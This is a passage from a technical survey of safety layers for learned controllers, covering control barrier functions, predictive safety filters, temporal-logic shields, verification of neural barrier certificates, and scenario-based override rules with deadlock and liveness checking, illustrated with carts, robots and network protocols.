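The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. It shows that a system stays in the safe set if and only if h never decreases at the edge of the set, where h = 0. Some later methods did not let h decrease anywhere, which would stop the robot from approaching the wall at all. The modern condition is less strict:

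ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The function h may fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly near the edge. If the condition always holds, h is at least h(0)·e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the wall and α is 0.5 per second. Then h = 3 − 1 = 2 metres. As the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre per second. If the learned controller proposes 2 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1, but it leaves a proposal of 0.7 unchanged. At 2 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

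In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If the controller proposes u₀, the filter finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

Finding the closest command that meets the condition is easy for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes without a command and g describes the command's effect. Here ḣ depends linearly on u, so the condition divides the possible commands along a straight boundary. If u₀ is on the wrong side, the filter moves it to the closest point on the boundary. If the commands have no limits, a formula gives that point directly.

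Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the condition requires it to move back toward the set. For example, if the robot ends up 0.8 metres from the wall, h is −0.2 and the robot must back away at 0.1 metres per second or more.

The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, but the condition depends on α. A robot that can stop instantly is in no danger at 2 metres per second when it is 3 metres from the wall, and with α = 2 the filter would let it approach at up to 4 metres per second. The change is therefore minimal in a weaker sense than for shields computed from a game, which block an action only if it could make a violation unavoidable.

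### Vehicles that cannot stop at once

Many vehicles take acceleration commands, not speed commands. The function h = d − 1 does not work for them, because its rate of change is −v, which the current acceleration does not affect. Ames and colleagues solve this by also constraining the second derivative of h, which does depend on acceleration. They used this method to keep a simulated walking robot's feet on stepping stones.

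Engineers can also include speed in h. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car in front, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. With τ = 2 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must stay at least 40 metres behind. In their design, the car must keep this gap even if it cannot hold the driver's chosen speed. They tested the approach on small wheeled robots.

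Another method starts from a manoeuvre such as hard braking and defines h as the smallest safety margin that the vehicle would have during it. If the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so

h = d − 1 − v²/2.

At 3 metres from the wall and a speed of 1 metre per second, h is 1.5. With α = 0.5, the filter requires the robot to brake at 0.25 metres per second squared or more. At the same distance and 2 metres per second, h is 0 and only full braking satisfies the condition.

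The states where this h is zero or more are the recoverable states of a Simplex design with braking as the backup. The filter gradually adjusts the learned controller's command as the margin shrinks, instead of handing control to the backup as Simplex does.

### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid having to find h for the whole state space. Their predictive safety filter looks for a plan of N commands that meets three requirements:

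- The first command is as close as possible to the one the learned controller proposed.
- Every command and every predicted state stays within its limits.
- The last predicted state lies in a small set where engineers already know how to keep the system safe.

The filter executes only the first command and then plans again. If it cannot find a new full-length plan, it looks for a shorter one covering the steps that remain from the last successful plan. Once those steps run out, the system is in the known safe set and a simple controller takes over.

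For the cart from the earlier sections, the known safe set could be all states in which the cart is at rest on the track. At d = 3 and v = 2, no safe plan begins with acceleration. With a horizon of three steps, the filter finds the plan "coast, brake, brake", so it lets the cart coast. With two steps, the only plan that ends at rest is "brake, brake", so the filter would forbid coasting. A short horizon can therefore make the filter stricter than necessary.

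A barrier function summarises future safety in one number, so the filter only has to check how fast that number is changing. A predictive filter plans a trajectory at every step, which means solving a larger optimisation problem, but engineers need only a small safe set to start from, and the plan also serves as a backup designed for the current situation. For the cart with a side track, a long enough planning horizon would let the filter find the escape that "always brake" misses.

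Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for a model learned from data. They then assume that the real state lies within a tube around the predicted one. The tube widens over time, so the filter leaves larger margins for later steps. The system stays safe with a chosen probability, provided the model's uncertainty estimates are right.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small errors in the model can leave the filter with no valid plan. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it permits temporary violations of the limits. They prove that solving it guides the system back towards states where the original filter works, much as an ordinary barrier function steers a robot back from the wall.

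Keeping corrections small can cause problems. Jin and colleagues note that a safety layer that intervenes only at the last moment may make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe set or leave a robot stuck short of its goal.

### Temporal logic over real values

A barrier function can keep a system inside a set, but many requirements depend on what happened earlier, such as a rule that a valve must hold its setting for three seconds. Engineers can express these requirements easily in temporal logic, but to use an ordinary shield they must first divide speeds and distances into a finite number of bands. Könighofer and colleagues explain that no algorithm can compute the most permissive safety layer for every continuous system. Researchers therefore restrict the kinds of system or specification they handle.

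Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, use an extension of linear temporal logic in which a formula can contain comparisons between numbers. In their example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the controller answers with an integer y. The specification has two rules:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x.

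Suppose x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next. At the second step, y must be above 9 and at most 10, so the only permitted value is 10. If the learned controller proposes 11, the shield changes it to 10.

To build the shield, a program replaces each comparison, such as "x < 10", with a yes-or-no variable. It adds a formula that records which combinations of values are possible. For example, when x is 5, y cannot be both above 9 and at most x. Existing synthesis programs can solve the resulting specification. While the system runs, a solver finds a number that fits the chosen yes-or-no values. The method works for any theory of numbers in which an algorithm can decide the necessary formulas, including some with multiplication.

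Rodríguez and colleagues offer two versions of the shield. One follows a single winning strategy and accepts a proposal only if it satisfies the same comparisons as the strategy's answer. If x is 15 and the strategy requires a y above 9, this shield rejects a proposed y of 6 even though 6 is harmless. The other version uses the whole winning region and would accept 6, but it takes longer to compute. Both can return the permitted number closest to the proposal.

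On 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, the new shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce an output value, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the older method. Finding the closest safe value took about 0.17 milliseconds. The method is fast on these small specifications, but the results don't show that it would be fast for a complicated robot.

### Continuous shields that always have an answer

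A solver can look for a safe command at each step without any preparation, but it may find that none exists. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out before the robot starts by checking that the specification is realisable. Here, this means that for every possible sensor reading and every state of the shield's memory, at least one command satisfies the rules.

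The main test used a simulated robot that had to reach a target among unknown obstacles. The robot measured distances in 23 directions and chose how far to move and turn. The collision rules forbid a turn if an obstacle is too close on the relevant side, and limit each movement to the free distance ahead. Other rules keep the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. To apply them, the shield divides positions and actions into cells and stores the latest ones.

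If a formula can refer freely to earlier numerical values, no algorithm is guaranteed to finish checking whether it is realisable. Kim and colleagues avoid such references by assuming that the present state and action fully determine the relevant part of the next state. For a robot on a line, they replace "the new position is the old position plus the step" with "if position plus step lies in region r now, the robot is in region r next".

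For the loop rules, the check found a fault that testing alone would have missed. With a coarse division of the actions and a memory of 100 steps, the shield found no permitted action at some point in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a finer division, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the check proved that it still could.

Kim and colleagues then ran five controllers 500 times each with settings that had passed the check, including one "unsafe" controller that received no distance readings. The table gives the share of runs that reached the target, followed by the share that ended in a collision.

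| Controller | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Expert B | 88%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Moderate A | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| Moderate B | 85%, 4% | 85%, 0% | 87%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Unsafe | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

With only the collision rules, robots that would otherwise have crashed often moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rules helped some of them escape. The gains were large for the unsafe controller but small for the four ordinary controllers, about the size of the variation between repeated experiments. Choosing the closest safe action raised the unsafe controller's success rate by another 22 percentage points.

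The unsafe controller still crashed in about 1% of runs under the full shield. Kim and colleagues attribute this to obstacles that the robot's sensors did not fully detect, and say that more sensors would prevent these crashes. The proof guarantees that the shield can always satisfy its rules, but the rules use only the distances the robot measures.

In a second test, four simulated agents had to swap sides without coming too close to one another. They had not learned to avoid collisions, and the shield had complete information about their positions. With the shield, success rates rose from 53–66% to 93–97%, and there were no collisions.

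The check can be too strict because it also covers states that a shielded robot would never reach. The shield doesn't yet run in real time, and Kim and colleagues consider it hard to write rules that are both sensible and realisable.

### Barrier functions for tasks with deadlines

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses barrier functions to make a robot complete tasks on time. One task is to visit a moving charging station at least once every 90 time steps. The deadline makes this a safety property, as it did for the drone that had to arrive within 30 minutes.

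For a single visit, their barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the journey could take. Suppose the charger is 10 metres away and can move 0.1 metres per step, and 50 steps remain. In the worst case, the charger moves 5 metres further away, so the robot must travel 15 metres. If the robot can travel 1 metre per step but a disturbance can slow it by 0.2 metres per step, the journey takes at most 15 / 0.8 = 18.75 steps. This leaves 50 − 18.75 = 31.25 steps to spare, which the learned controller can use for its main task. As the spare time runs out, the filter adds the smallest correction that gets the robot to the charger on time. For several visits, the program finds a feasible order and applies the most urgent barrier function.

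When the robot's speed limit makes the condition impossible to meet, the filter relaxes the condition by an amount ε, at a high penalty. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then late by at most ε/γ steps, where γ has the same role as α above. However, the filter determines ε during the run, so this bound is not known in advance.

In simulation tests run while the controller was learning, the robot met the charging requirement at a rate of 99.56% with two moving chargers. The rate fell to 95.2% on a harder task, which also required the robot to visit two randomly moving targets within set times and stay 10 steps at each. Most failures were late arrivals. The robot also earned less reward because it had to leave its main task for these visits.

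The simulated robot could immediately move in any direction. A car has to turn first, which makes the longest possible journey time harder to calculate. Yüksel and colleagues suggest a cautious estimate for such vehicles but do not work it out in full.

### Learned barrier functions and what they guarantee

The main criticism of barrier functions is that a valid h is hard to find for a complex system. In every safe state, at least one command that the motors can carry out must satisfy the condition on h. Sum-of-squares programming, an established method, can search for h automatically, but it generally needs the system's equations to be polynomials. Könighofer and colleagues describe work by Cheng and colleagues that uses only linear functions with a constant term, which are easy to compute but make the filter overly cautious.

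Many researchers now train a neural network to represent h. The training program samples states and penalises the network wherever it breaks the condition, which proves nothing about the states between the samples. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that several well-known methods for groups of robots never verify the trained network. One of them, GCBF+, has a proof that any function meeting its conditions keeps any number of robots safe, but its developers did not prove that their trained network meets those conditions. Without verification, the evidence for a trained network's safety is experimental.

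Verifying the network can restore the full guarantee. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that divides the state space into small regions and calculates simple upper and lower bounds on h and its rate of change in each. If the bounds prove that the condition holds in a region, that region needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, the network is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the program splits the region and checks the smaller pieces.

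They completely verified networks for six test systems. Two networks with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, a general solver. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. Verification remains difficult for some systems even when the network is small, and one small network needed about 36 minutes and three million regions. A verified network's guarantee is as strong as that of a function derived by hand, but it still depends on the model of how the system moves.

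*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the proof into training. The program evaluates the network on whole sets of states, not single samples, and a training error of zero proves that the resulting barrier certificate is valid. Barrier certificates show that a system is safe as it stands and are not designed to correct commands.

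Other methods do not need an exact model. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) learn h and the safe set from recorded single steps of the system. They assume a known limit L on how much the next state can change when the current state or command changes slightly. Their method requires a safety margin proportional to L and to the distance between neighbouring samples. With this margin, the guarantee also covers the states between samples, with no probability of error. But if engineers estimate L from data and set it too low, the proof no longer applies. The researchers demonstrated the method only on systems with two state variables, and covering a space takes many more samples as the number of variables grows.

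Wind or a new payload can also change how a vehicle moves after deployment. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) updates the model during operation and estimates how large its error may be. The filter is cautious while the estimated error is large and becomes less cautious as data arrive. Its guarantee holds with a stated probability and assumes that the system changes smoothly.

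The specification may also change, for instance when engineers discover a new unsafe region. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) keeps the old barrier certificate where the change has no effect and adds a new piece for the affected area. The paper proves that the combined certificate is valid if both pieces meet the required conditions and the system starts in the unaffected area. Engineers then don't have to recompute the whole certificate each time they add a restriction.

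## Overrides written as scenarios

Engineers will probably keep adding override rules after deployment, so David Harel, Guy Katz and colleagues propose scenario-based programming, also called behavioural programming, in which each new rule is a new piece of program and the existing pieces stay as they are. A program consists of scenarios, each describing one wanted or unwanted behaviour. The approach grew out of a visual language that Harel and Werner Damm published in 2001.

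Scenarios influence one another only through events, such as "open the hot tap". In *Behavioral Programming* (Harel, Marron and Weiss, 2012), each scenario can request an event, wait for it without requesting it, or block it.

### A tank with two taps

Katz introduces the method with a water tank that has a hot tap and a cold tap. A scenario called AddHotWater waits for the event WaterLow and then requests the event AddHot three times. AddColdWater does the same with AddCold.

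The program runs in rounds. Each scenario runs until it reaches a synchronization point, where it pauses and lists the events it requests, waits for and blocks. When all the scenarios have paused, an execution engine selects one event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. The scenarios that requested or waited for this event continue to their next synchronization point, and the others stay paused.

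With only these two scenarios, the three hot and three cold portions can arrive in any of 20 orders. To keep the temperature steady, an engineer adds a scenario called Stability, which blocks AddCold until AddHot has occurred, then blocks AddHot until AddCold has occurred, and so on. After WaterLow, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Requested | Blocked by Stability | Event selected |
|---|---|---|---|
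| 1 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 2 | AddHot, AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |
| 3 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |

The pattern continues until all six portions are in the tank, so only one order is possible. The engineer has not changed the code for either tap and can undo the new rule by deleting Stability.

### The formal definition

Formally, a scenario is a tuple (Q, q₀, δ, R, B):

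- Q is its set of states, one for each synchronization point, and q₀ is the state in which it starts.
- R(q) is the set of events it requests in state q, and B(q) is the set it blocks there.
- δ(q, e) is the state it moves to when event e occurs in state q.

Scenarios do not need a separate set for the events they wait for, because a scenario that waits for e has a transition for e. An event that does not concern the scenario leaves its state unchanged.

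When n scenarios run together, the state of the program is the list q = (q₁, …, qₙ) of their individual states. The engine may select any event in

E(q) = (R₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(qₙ)) \ (B₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(qₙ)),

which contains everything that some scenario requests, minus everything that some scenario blocks. Every scenario then moves according to its own δ. If E(q) is empty, the program stops.

The order in which engineers add scenarios does not affect this set, and a single block overrides any number of requests. A new scenario that only waits and blocks can therefore remove runs but never create one. The program still satisfies every safety property it satisfied before, but it may no longer finish its work.

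The definition does not specify which event the engine selects when E(q) contains several. Some engines choose at random. The engine in *From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code* (Ashrov, Yaacov and Katz, 2026) attaches a priority to each request. It discards the blocked events first, so a priority cannot override a block, and then chooses at random among the remaining events with the strongest priority.

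### The network as a scenario

Katz represents a neural network in such a program as a scenario that waits for an input event, requests every possible output event, and then waits for the next input. The other scenarios treat any of these outputs as possible. When the program runs, the engine evaluates the real network and selects the event for its highest-scoring output.

Two conventions govern how the other scenarios may interact with the network:

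- A dedicated sensor scenario requests the input events. The others may wait for inputs but may not block them.
- Only the network's scenario may request outputs. The others may wait for outputs or block them.

The engine takes the highest-scoring output that no scenario blocks. An override scenario can force one action by blocking all the others, or it can block one action and leave the network to choose from the rest. Together, the blocks form a mask like those Krasowski and colleagues describe, except that many small scenarios each contribute part of it. Katz thinks the network will still be needed as the set of rules grows, because the rules often only forbid some actions and rely on the network to rank the rest.

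A network that reads real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so engineers cannot define an event for each one, but they can use events that carry values. A scenario waits for a single input event and reads the inputs x1 and x2 from it. Scenarios can also request and block ranges of values. If one scenario requests an integer of at least 5 and another blocks all values from 7 upwards, a constraint solver finds a value that satisfies both, such as 6.

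*Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) measures how much time and memory the solver saves in BPpy, a Python library for scenario-based programming. In a puzzle about filling buckets, listing every combination of water levels as a separate event took time and memory that grew exponentially with the buckets' capacity, while the time and memory needed with a solver remained constant. In a geometrical puzzle with many equations over real numbers, the solver also slowed down considerably.

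Katz (2021), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules*, extends the method to recurrent networks, which carry information over from earlier inputs.

### When the network gives probabilities

Some controllers assign each action a probability and choose at random according to those probabilities. Ashrov and Katz worked with such a controller for a small mobile robot. In their example, a network outputs Forward 0.2, Left 0.5 and Right 0.3. Their engine draws an action with these probabilities and, if a scenario blocks it, draws again until it gets an allowed one.

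Suppose a scenario blocks Forward because there is an obstacle ahead. The engine may draw Left at the first attempt, or at the second after drawing Forward once, or at the third after drawing Forward twice. The probability that the robot turns left is therefore

0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.2² · 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625.

The probability of Right is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Left and Right keep their ratio of 5 to 3, as they would under a mask. The engine draws 1.25 times on average here, but it would draw 100 times on average if the network gave the blocked action a probability of 0.99. A program could avoid the repeated draws by rescaling the other probabilities directly.

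### From an override rule to a scenario

The override rule (x1 > 0 and x2 < x1, true, y2) becomes a scenario with two states. In its starting state, the scenario waits for an input. If the input satisfies the condition, the scenario moves to its other state, where it blocks y1 until the engine selects an output. Since y2 is the only alternative, the engine has to select it, and the scenario then returns to its starting state. Engineers can translate any rule of the form (P, true, α) the same way, by blocking every output except α.

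A rule that also has a condition on the network's output is harder to translate. For example, DeepRM's rule changes the choice to "pass" if the network selects an empty slot in the job queue. Katz's scenario for a five-slot queue waits for the input, reads which slots are empty, and blocks the outputs that would start a job from one of them. It never blocks "pass", so it cannot stop the program by itself.

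The scenario differs slightly from the original rule because it lets the network's next-best choice through, and that choice may be a real job. This is arguably an improvement, since real jobs are less likely to be left waiting.

Blocking alone does not allow an exact translation. The engine notifies a scenario of the selected output only after the event has occurred, so the scenario cannot react to the network's choice within the same step. Ashrov and Katz met this limit when they wanted to halve the sending rate chosen by a network. They proposed modifier scenarios, which can inspect the event the engine is about to select and replace it in the same step.

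### Making the network try something else

Override rules usually forbid something, but engineers may also want to ensure that a controller does not repeat one choice forever. Katz discusses Custard, which uses a neural network to decide how fast to send data over the internet. Researchers had asked whether it might keep the same low rate under steady conditions and so never detect that more bandwidth was available.

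A scenario can prevent such repetition by counting. In the small example network, it waits for three consecutive y2 outputs and then blocks y2 once, so the network has to choose a different output. The version for Custard waits until the inputs and outputs have been identical for ten rounds and then blocks the repeated output.

Katz presents these as liveness rules. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, however, "y2 never occurs four times in a row" is a safety property, because a violation is visible at the fourth y2. It implies the liveness requirement that the network keeps trying other actions, just as a 30-minute deadline implies that the drone arrives. The rules therefore add a number, three or ten, that is not in the liveness requirement. Blocking the output in each round with a small probability would avoid a fixed number. At 1%, the chance of 500 rounds without a block is about 0.7%,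 and a block eventually occurs with probability 1.

Either version will sometimes block a correct action. The Custard scenario also requires only a different rate, not necessarily a higher one, so the network's next-best choice could be lower. Katz suggests that engineers may want to apply the rule only when network conditions are good as well as steady.

### Two reasonable rules that stop the program

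A deadlock is a state in which the scenarios block every event that they request. Katz shows how it can arise from two rules already described. One engineer adds the scenario that blocks y1 whenever x1 > 0 and x2 < x1. Another worries that the network might always recommend y2, and adds the scenario that blocks y2 after three repetitions. Suppose the input is then x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 in every round:

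| Round | Blocked by the input rule | Blocked by the repetition rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 2 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 3 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 4 | y1 | y2 | none |

In the fourth round the network has no output left, and the program ends. Neither rule is wrong by itself, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would probably approve both.

The two cart rules that conflicted as ordinary code also conflict as scenarios. "Brake when d is 3 or less" blocks coasting and accelerating, while "accelerate when v = 0" blocks braking and coasting. At d = 0 and v = 0, they block all three actions, and the program stops regardless of which rule is newer. Because the cart is at rest, this is better than the crash that the same rules could cause in ordinary code. A moving cart would be left without a controller, so the engineers would need a backup to take over.

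A single blocking scenario can also cause a deadlock. In one example, *From Stories to Bugs* (2026) uses one scenario that requests three presses of a green button and another that requests ten presses of a red one. The presses can occur in 286 orders. Adding a scenario that blocks two green presses in a row leaves 165 orders in which all thirteen presses take place, without any change to the other two scenarios. But the engine has no look-ahead and may select all ten red presses first. After the first green press, the second is then blocked because no red press remains to separate them.

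*Behavioral Programming*, by the method's inventors, acknowledges that combining behaviours written independently raises questions about conflicting requirements.

### Searching for deadlocks in advance

A model checker can find a deadlock before the program is in use. It starts from the initial state, follows every event the engine could select, and looks for a reachable state in which E(q) is empty. If it finds one, it reports the sequence of events that leads there. *Model-checking behavioral programs* (Harel, Lampert and colleagues, 2011) presented such a tool for scenarios written in Java. The tool works on the program itself, so engineers do not have to translate the program into a special language. Katz proposes running this check each time someone adds a rule, and using the reported sequence to correct the rules in conflict.

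The checker treats the network as a scenario that may produce any output, so it does not have to analyse the network's weights. Its result therefore covers every network with the same inputs and outputs, and a program that passes remains free of deadlocks after the network is retrained. However, the checker may report a deadlock that the actual network would never cause.

A bigger obstacle is the number of states, which can multiply with every scenario. Yaacov and colleagues compared an explicit checker, which visits states one by one, with a symbolic checker they had built into BPpy. The symbolic checker examines each scenario separately and then represents sets of combined states as compact diagrams. Each check had a limit of 60 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

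| Program | Events | States | Explicit checker | Symbolic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and cold taps, largest version | 4 | 519,151 | over 60 minutes | 7.4 seconds |
| Six philosophers sharing forks | 36 | 30,862 | 56.8 seconds | over 60 minutes |
| Nine philosophers sharing forks | 54 | 3,299,501 | out of memory | over 60 minutes |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 69,502 | 31 minutes | over 60 minutes |

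The symbolic checker was much faster with few events and failed with many. A third method, bounded model checking, looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps. It handled nine philosophers in 11.2 seconds and tic-tac-toe in 26.1 seconds, but it would miss a deadlock beyond that number of steps. The symbolic checker also did not yet support events whose values come from a constraint solver, which are needed for a network with real-valued inputs.

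### The cart's one-step rule as a scenario

The one-step check for the cart, which blocks any action that would cause an immediate crash, is short when written as a scenario. Here v′ again stands for the speed after an action:

```
repeat forever:
    wait for Input(d, v)
    forbidden = every action for which d − v′ < 0
    wait for any action, while blocking those in forbidden
```

To check this rule, an engineer also has to describe how the cart moves, which another scenario can do. This scenario waits for an action, calculates the new d and v, and requests the next Input event with those values. Starting from d = 9 and v = 1, the checker then finds the sequence "accelerate, coast, coast, accelerate", which takes the cart to d = 7, 5, 3 and then 0, where v = 3. All three actions would then cause a crash, so the rule blocks them all and the program is in deadlock. The checker can find two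 more deadlocks, at d = 0 and v = 2 and at d = 1 and v = 3.

The checker reports where the program stops, but the mistake came earlier, when the rule allowed the cart to accelerate at d = 3. An engineer might respond by blocking every action that leads to one of the three deadlocks. The next check finds a new deadlock at d = 2 and v = 3, because braking there leads to d = 0 and v = 2, which the improved rule forbids. Once the engineer also blocks the actions leading to this state, no deadlock remains. These rounds of checking and correcting do by hand what the shield algorithm did when it worked backwards from the unsafe states.

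An engineer who works out the braking distance can skip these rounds and change the third line of the scenario to

forbidden = every action for which d < v′(v′ + 1)/2.

The Simplex decision module used this condition. The scenario notation gives the condition a clear place in the program, but a person has to supply it.

If the engineer leaves out the scenario for the cart's motion and lets the inputs take any values, the checker treats d = 0 and v = 3 as a possible input from the start. It reports the same three deadlocks for the faulty rule, but not whether the cart can reach those states. For the corrected rule it reports four, adding d = 2 and v = 3, so the corrected rule looks worse than the faulty one even though it keeps the cart out of all four states. Engineers can write override scenarios without an environment model, but for a system that keeps moving they need one to find out whether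 a reported deadlock matters.

### Liveness requirements in scenario programs

A program can also fail without stopping. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) uses a railway crossing as an example. Freight trains and maintenance trains must each come at least three times, so each type has a scenario that requests three arrivals. Passenger trains may arrive at any time. A later requirement is that a maintenance train must come between any two freight trains, so an engineer adds a scenario that blocks a second freight train until a maintenance train has come.

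If all three maintenance trains come first, only one freight train can follow, and the request for the next one stays blocked forever. A deadlock check would miss this because passenger trains keep arriving, so the program is not in deadlock. The problem arises because a request does not oblige the engine to select an event, and the standard engine can enforce only safety properties.

The researchers first tried to correct the program with a model checker and additional scenarios. One correction caused a deadlock after the freight and maintenance trains had finished. Another satisfied all the requirements, but only by making each type of train arrive exactly once in each of the first three rounds, which rules out many acceptable timetables.

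They therefore introduced a "must-finish" label for states in which a scenario still has something to achieve. A run is live if no scenario remains in must-finish states forever. To check that the label is expressive enough, they used a published collection of 55 common requirement patterns, 18 of which involve liveness, and wrote a short scenario for each.

The engine must look ahead to respect these labels, and the researchers offer two ways to do so. One converts the program's states into a single-player game, which the player wins if every scenario leaves its must-finish states again and again. An algorithm finds the states from which the player can still win, and the engine avoids events that lead to any other state. This method excludes no live run, so it does not restrict the timetable unnecessarily.

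The other way uses rewards. The program loses a point when it enters a must-finish state and gains a point when it leaves one, and an algorithm calculates the best total reward still obtainable after each event. The engine allows an event only if the points so far plus this best reward exceed −1. The researchers prove that the resulting runs are live with probability 1 if the values are exact.

Both methods have to go through all the program's states. For larger programs, the researchers instead trained a neural network on the rewards. In a version of the crossing with an estimated 11.6 billion states, the network learned a valid order of events in a median of 9 seconds. But it produced only one fixed order, and the proof does not cover the network. Engineers who used it to guard a learned controller would be relying on a second learned component to enforce the rule.

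Either method is also difficult to apply to override rules. In a one-player game, the program chooses every event, including when trains arrive. A robot's safety layer can choose among the network's outputs but cannot choose the sensor readings, so it needs a game in which the environment is an opponent, as when computing a shield.

### Synthesis from scenarios

Reactive synthesis solves games of this kind. *Spectra* (2019) describes a class of specifications called GR(1), for which efficient algorithms exist. An engineer writes assumptions about the environment and guarantees the system must provide. Each can describe the initial state, something that holds at every step, or something that happens infinitely often. A synthesis algorithm determines whether a controller can satisfy the specification and, if so, builds one. According to *Spectra*, researchers have applied this method to scenario-based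 specifications.

For the cart, the equations of motion would be an assumption and "d never falls below 0" would be a guarantee, and the algorithm could derive the braking condition on its own. The scenarios would then express the specification and the environment model. The result would be much like a shield, and would likewise need a sound model and a new computation after each rule change.

Yaacov and colleagues compared the time and memory that systematic search and reinforcement learning need to find one valid order of events, which is an easier task than building a controller that can respond to anything its environment does. Their program mixes pancake batter from n dry and n wet portions while keeping its thickness within limits. It should add blueberries once three quarters of the batter is in and the batter is thin enough, but some orders of mixing never allow this. The systematic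 search took about two to three minutes for n = 200 and about 15 minutes for n = 500. Reinforcement learning took 15 to 20 seconds in every case but used at least eleven times as much memory.

BPpy can also translate scenarios with probabilities, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance that the cart's brakes fail, into the PRISM language. TempestPy computes shields from models written in the same language. In principle, an engineer could describe the environment in scenarios and have a program compute the shield, but translating large models can be slow. For a generalised version of the Monty Hall puzzle with ten doors, the translation took about two minutes when the host opened four doors, over an hour with five, and more than two hours with six.

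### Scenarios written by a language model

Because scenarios are short and separate, researchers have begun using language models to write them. Berzack and Katz (2025), in *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, built a player for the board game Connect4 this way. They asked for one scenario at a time and inspected each before adding it, because requests for several at once often produced bloated or inconsistent code. In one case the model wrote a scenario to work out where a disc would land, which other scenarios already did. They then used formal verification to confirm that the program never broke the rules of the game, and also proved that it always wins after certain fixed opening moves.

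Ashrov and colleagues tested whether generated scenarios fit into an existing program. They wrote the card game Taki as a set of scenarios, some of which block illegal moves, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 add scenarios for a playing strategy. They also combined the generated strategy with a handwritten scenario that blocks a certain type of card while a sequence of cards is in progress. They ran 40,000 games in which neither player, one player or both used the handwritten scenario, and a monitoring scenario detected no deadlocks.

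The monitor only reports deadlocks that occur, and the researchers say their results do not guarantee that other configurations are free of conflicts. They tested a single generated strategy in one turn-based game. The extra scenario was also unlikely to cause a deadlock, because a player who cannot use the blocked card can still end the sequence, much as "pass" remains available in DeepRM. Override rules that leave a controller only one or two actions would be a harder test.

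## Trials of scenario-based overrides

Researchers have tried scenario-based overrides on a job scheduler, on controllers of internet traffic and on a small robot. Katz is an author of every study described here, so the evidence comes from people testing their own method. None of the studies compares the overrides with a shield on the same controller.

### Working code for DeepRM and Custard

Katz's evaluation consists of C++ scenarios for DeepRM's empty job slots and Custard's repeated sending rate. They show that an engineer can express both rules as short scenarios, but Katz reports no measurements of how the guarded systems perform.

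Measurements would be useful because both scenarios rely on the network's second choice. DeepRM's jobs may finish sooner or later than under the developers' own check, depending on how good those second choices are. For Custard, it would be useful to measure how often a forced change of rate finds spare bandwidth and how often it only changes a rate that was already right. Katz's 2021 extended version adds another case study.

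### A mode for Aurora that yields to other traffic

Aurora is a learned controller that runs on a computer sending data over the internet and sets the sending rate from measurements of throughput, delay and lost packets. Its developers asked whether it could learn to share a link fairly with other protocols, according to *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022).

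Ashrov and Katz gave a trained Aurora controller, without retraining it, a mode in which it yields to other traffic, which would suit a background download. In their program, a sensor scenario supplies the network's inputs, override scenarios change the sending rate the network chooses, and an actuator scenario applies the resulting rate.

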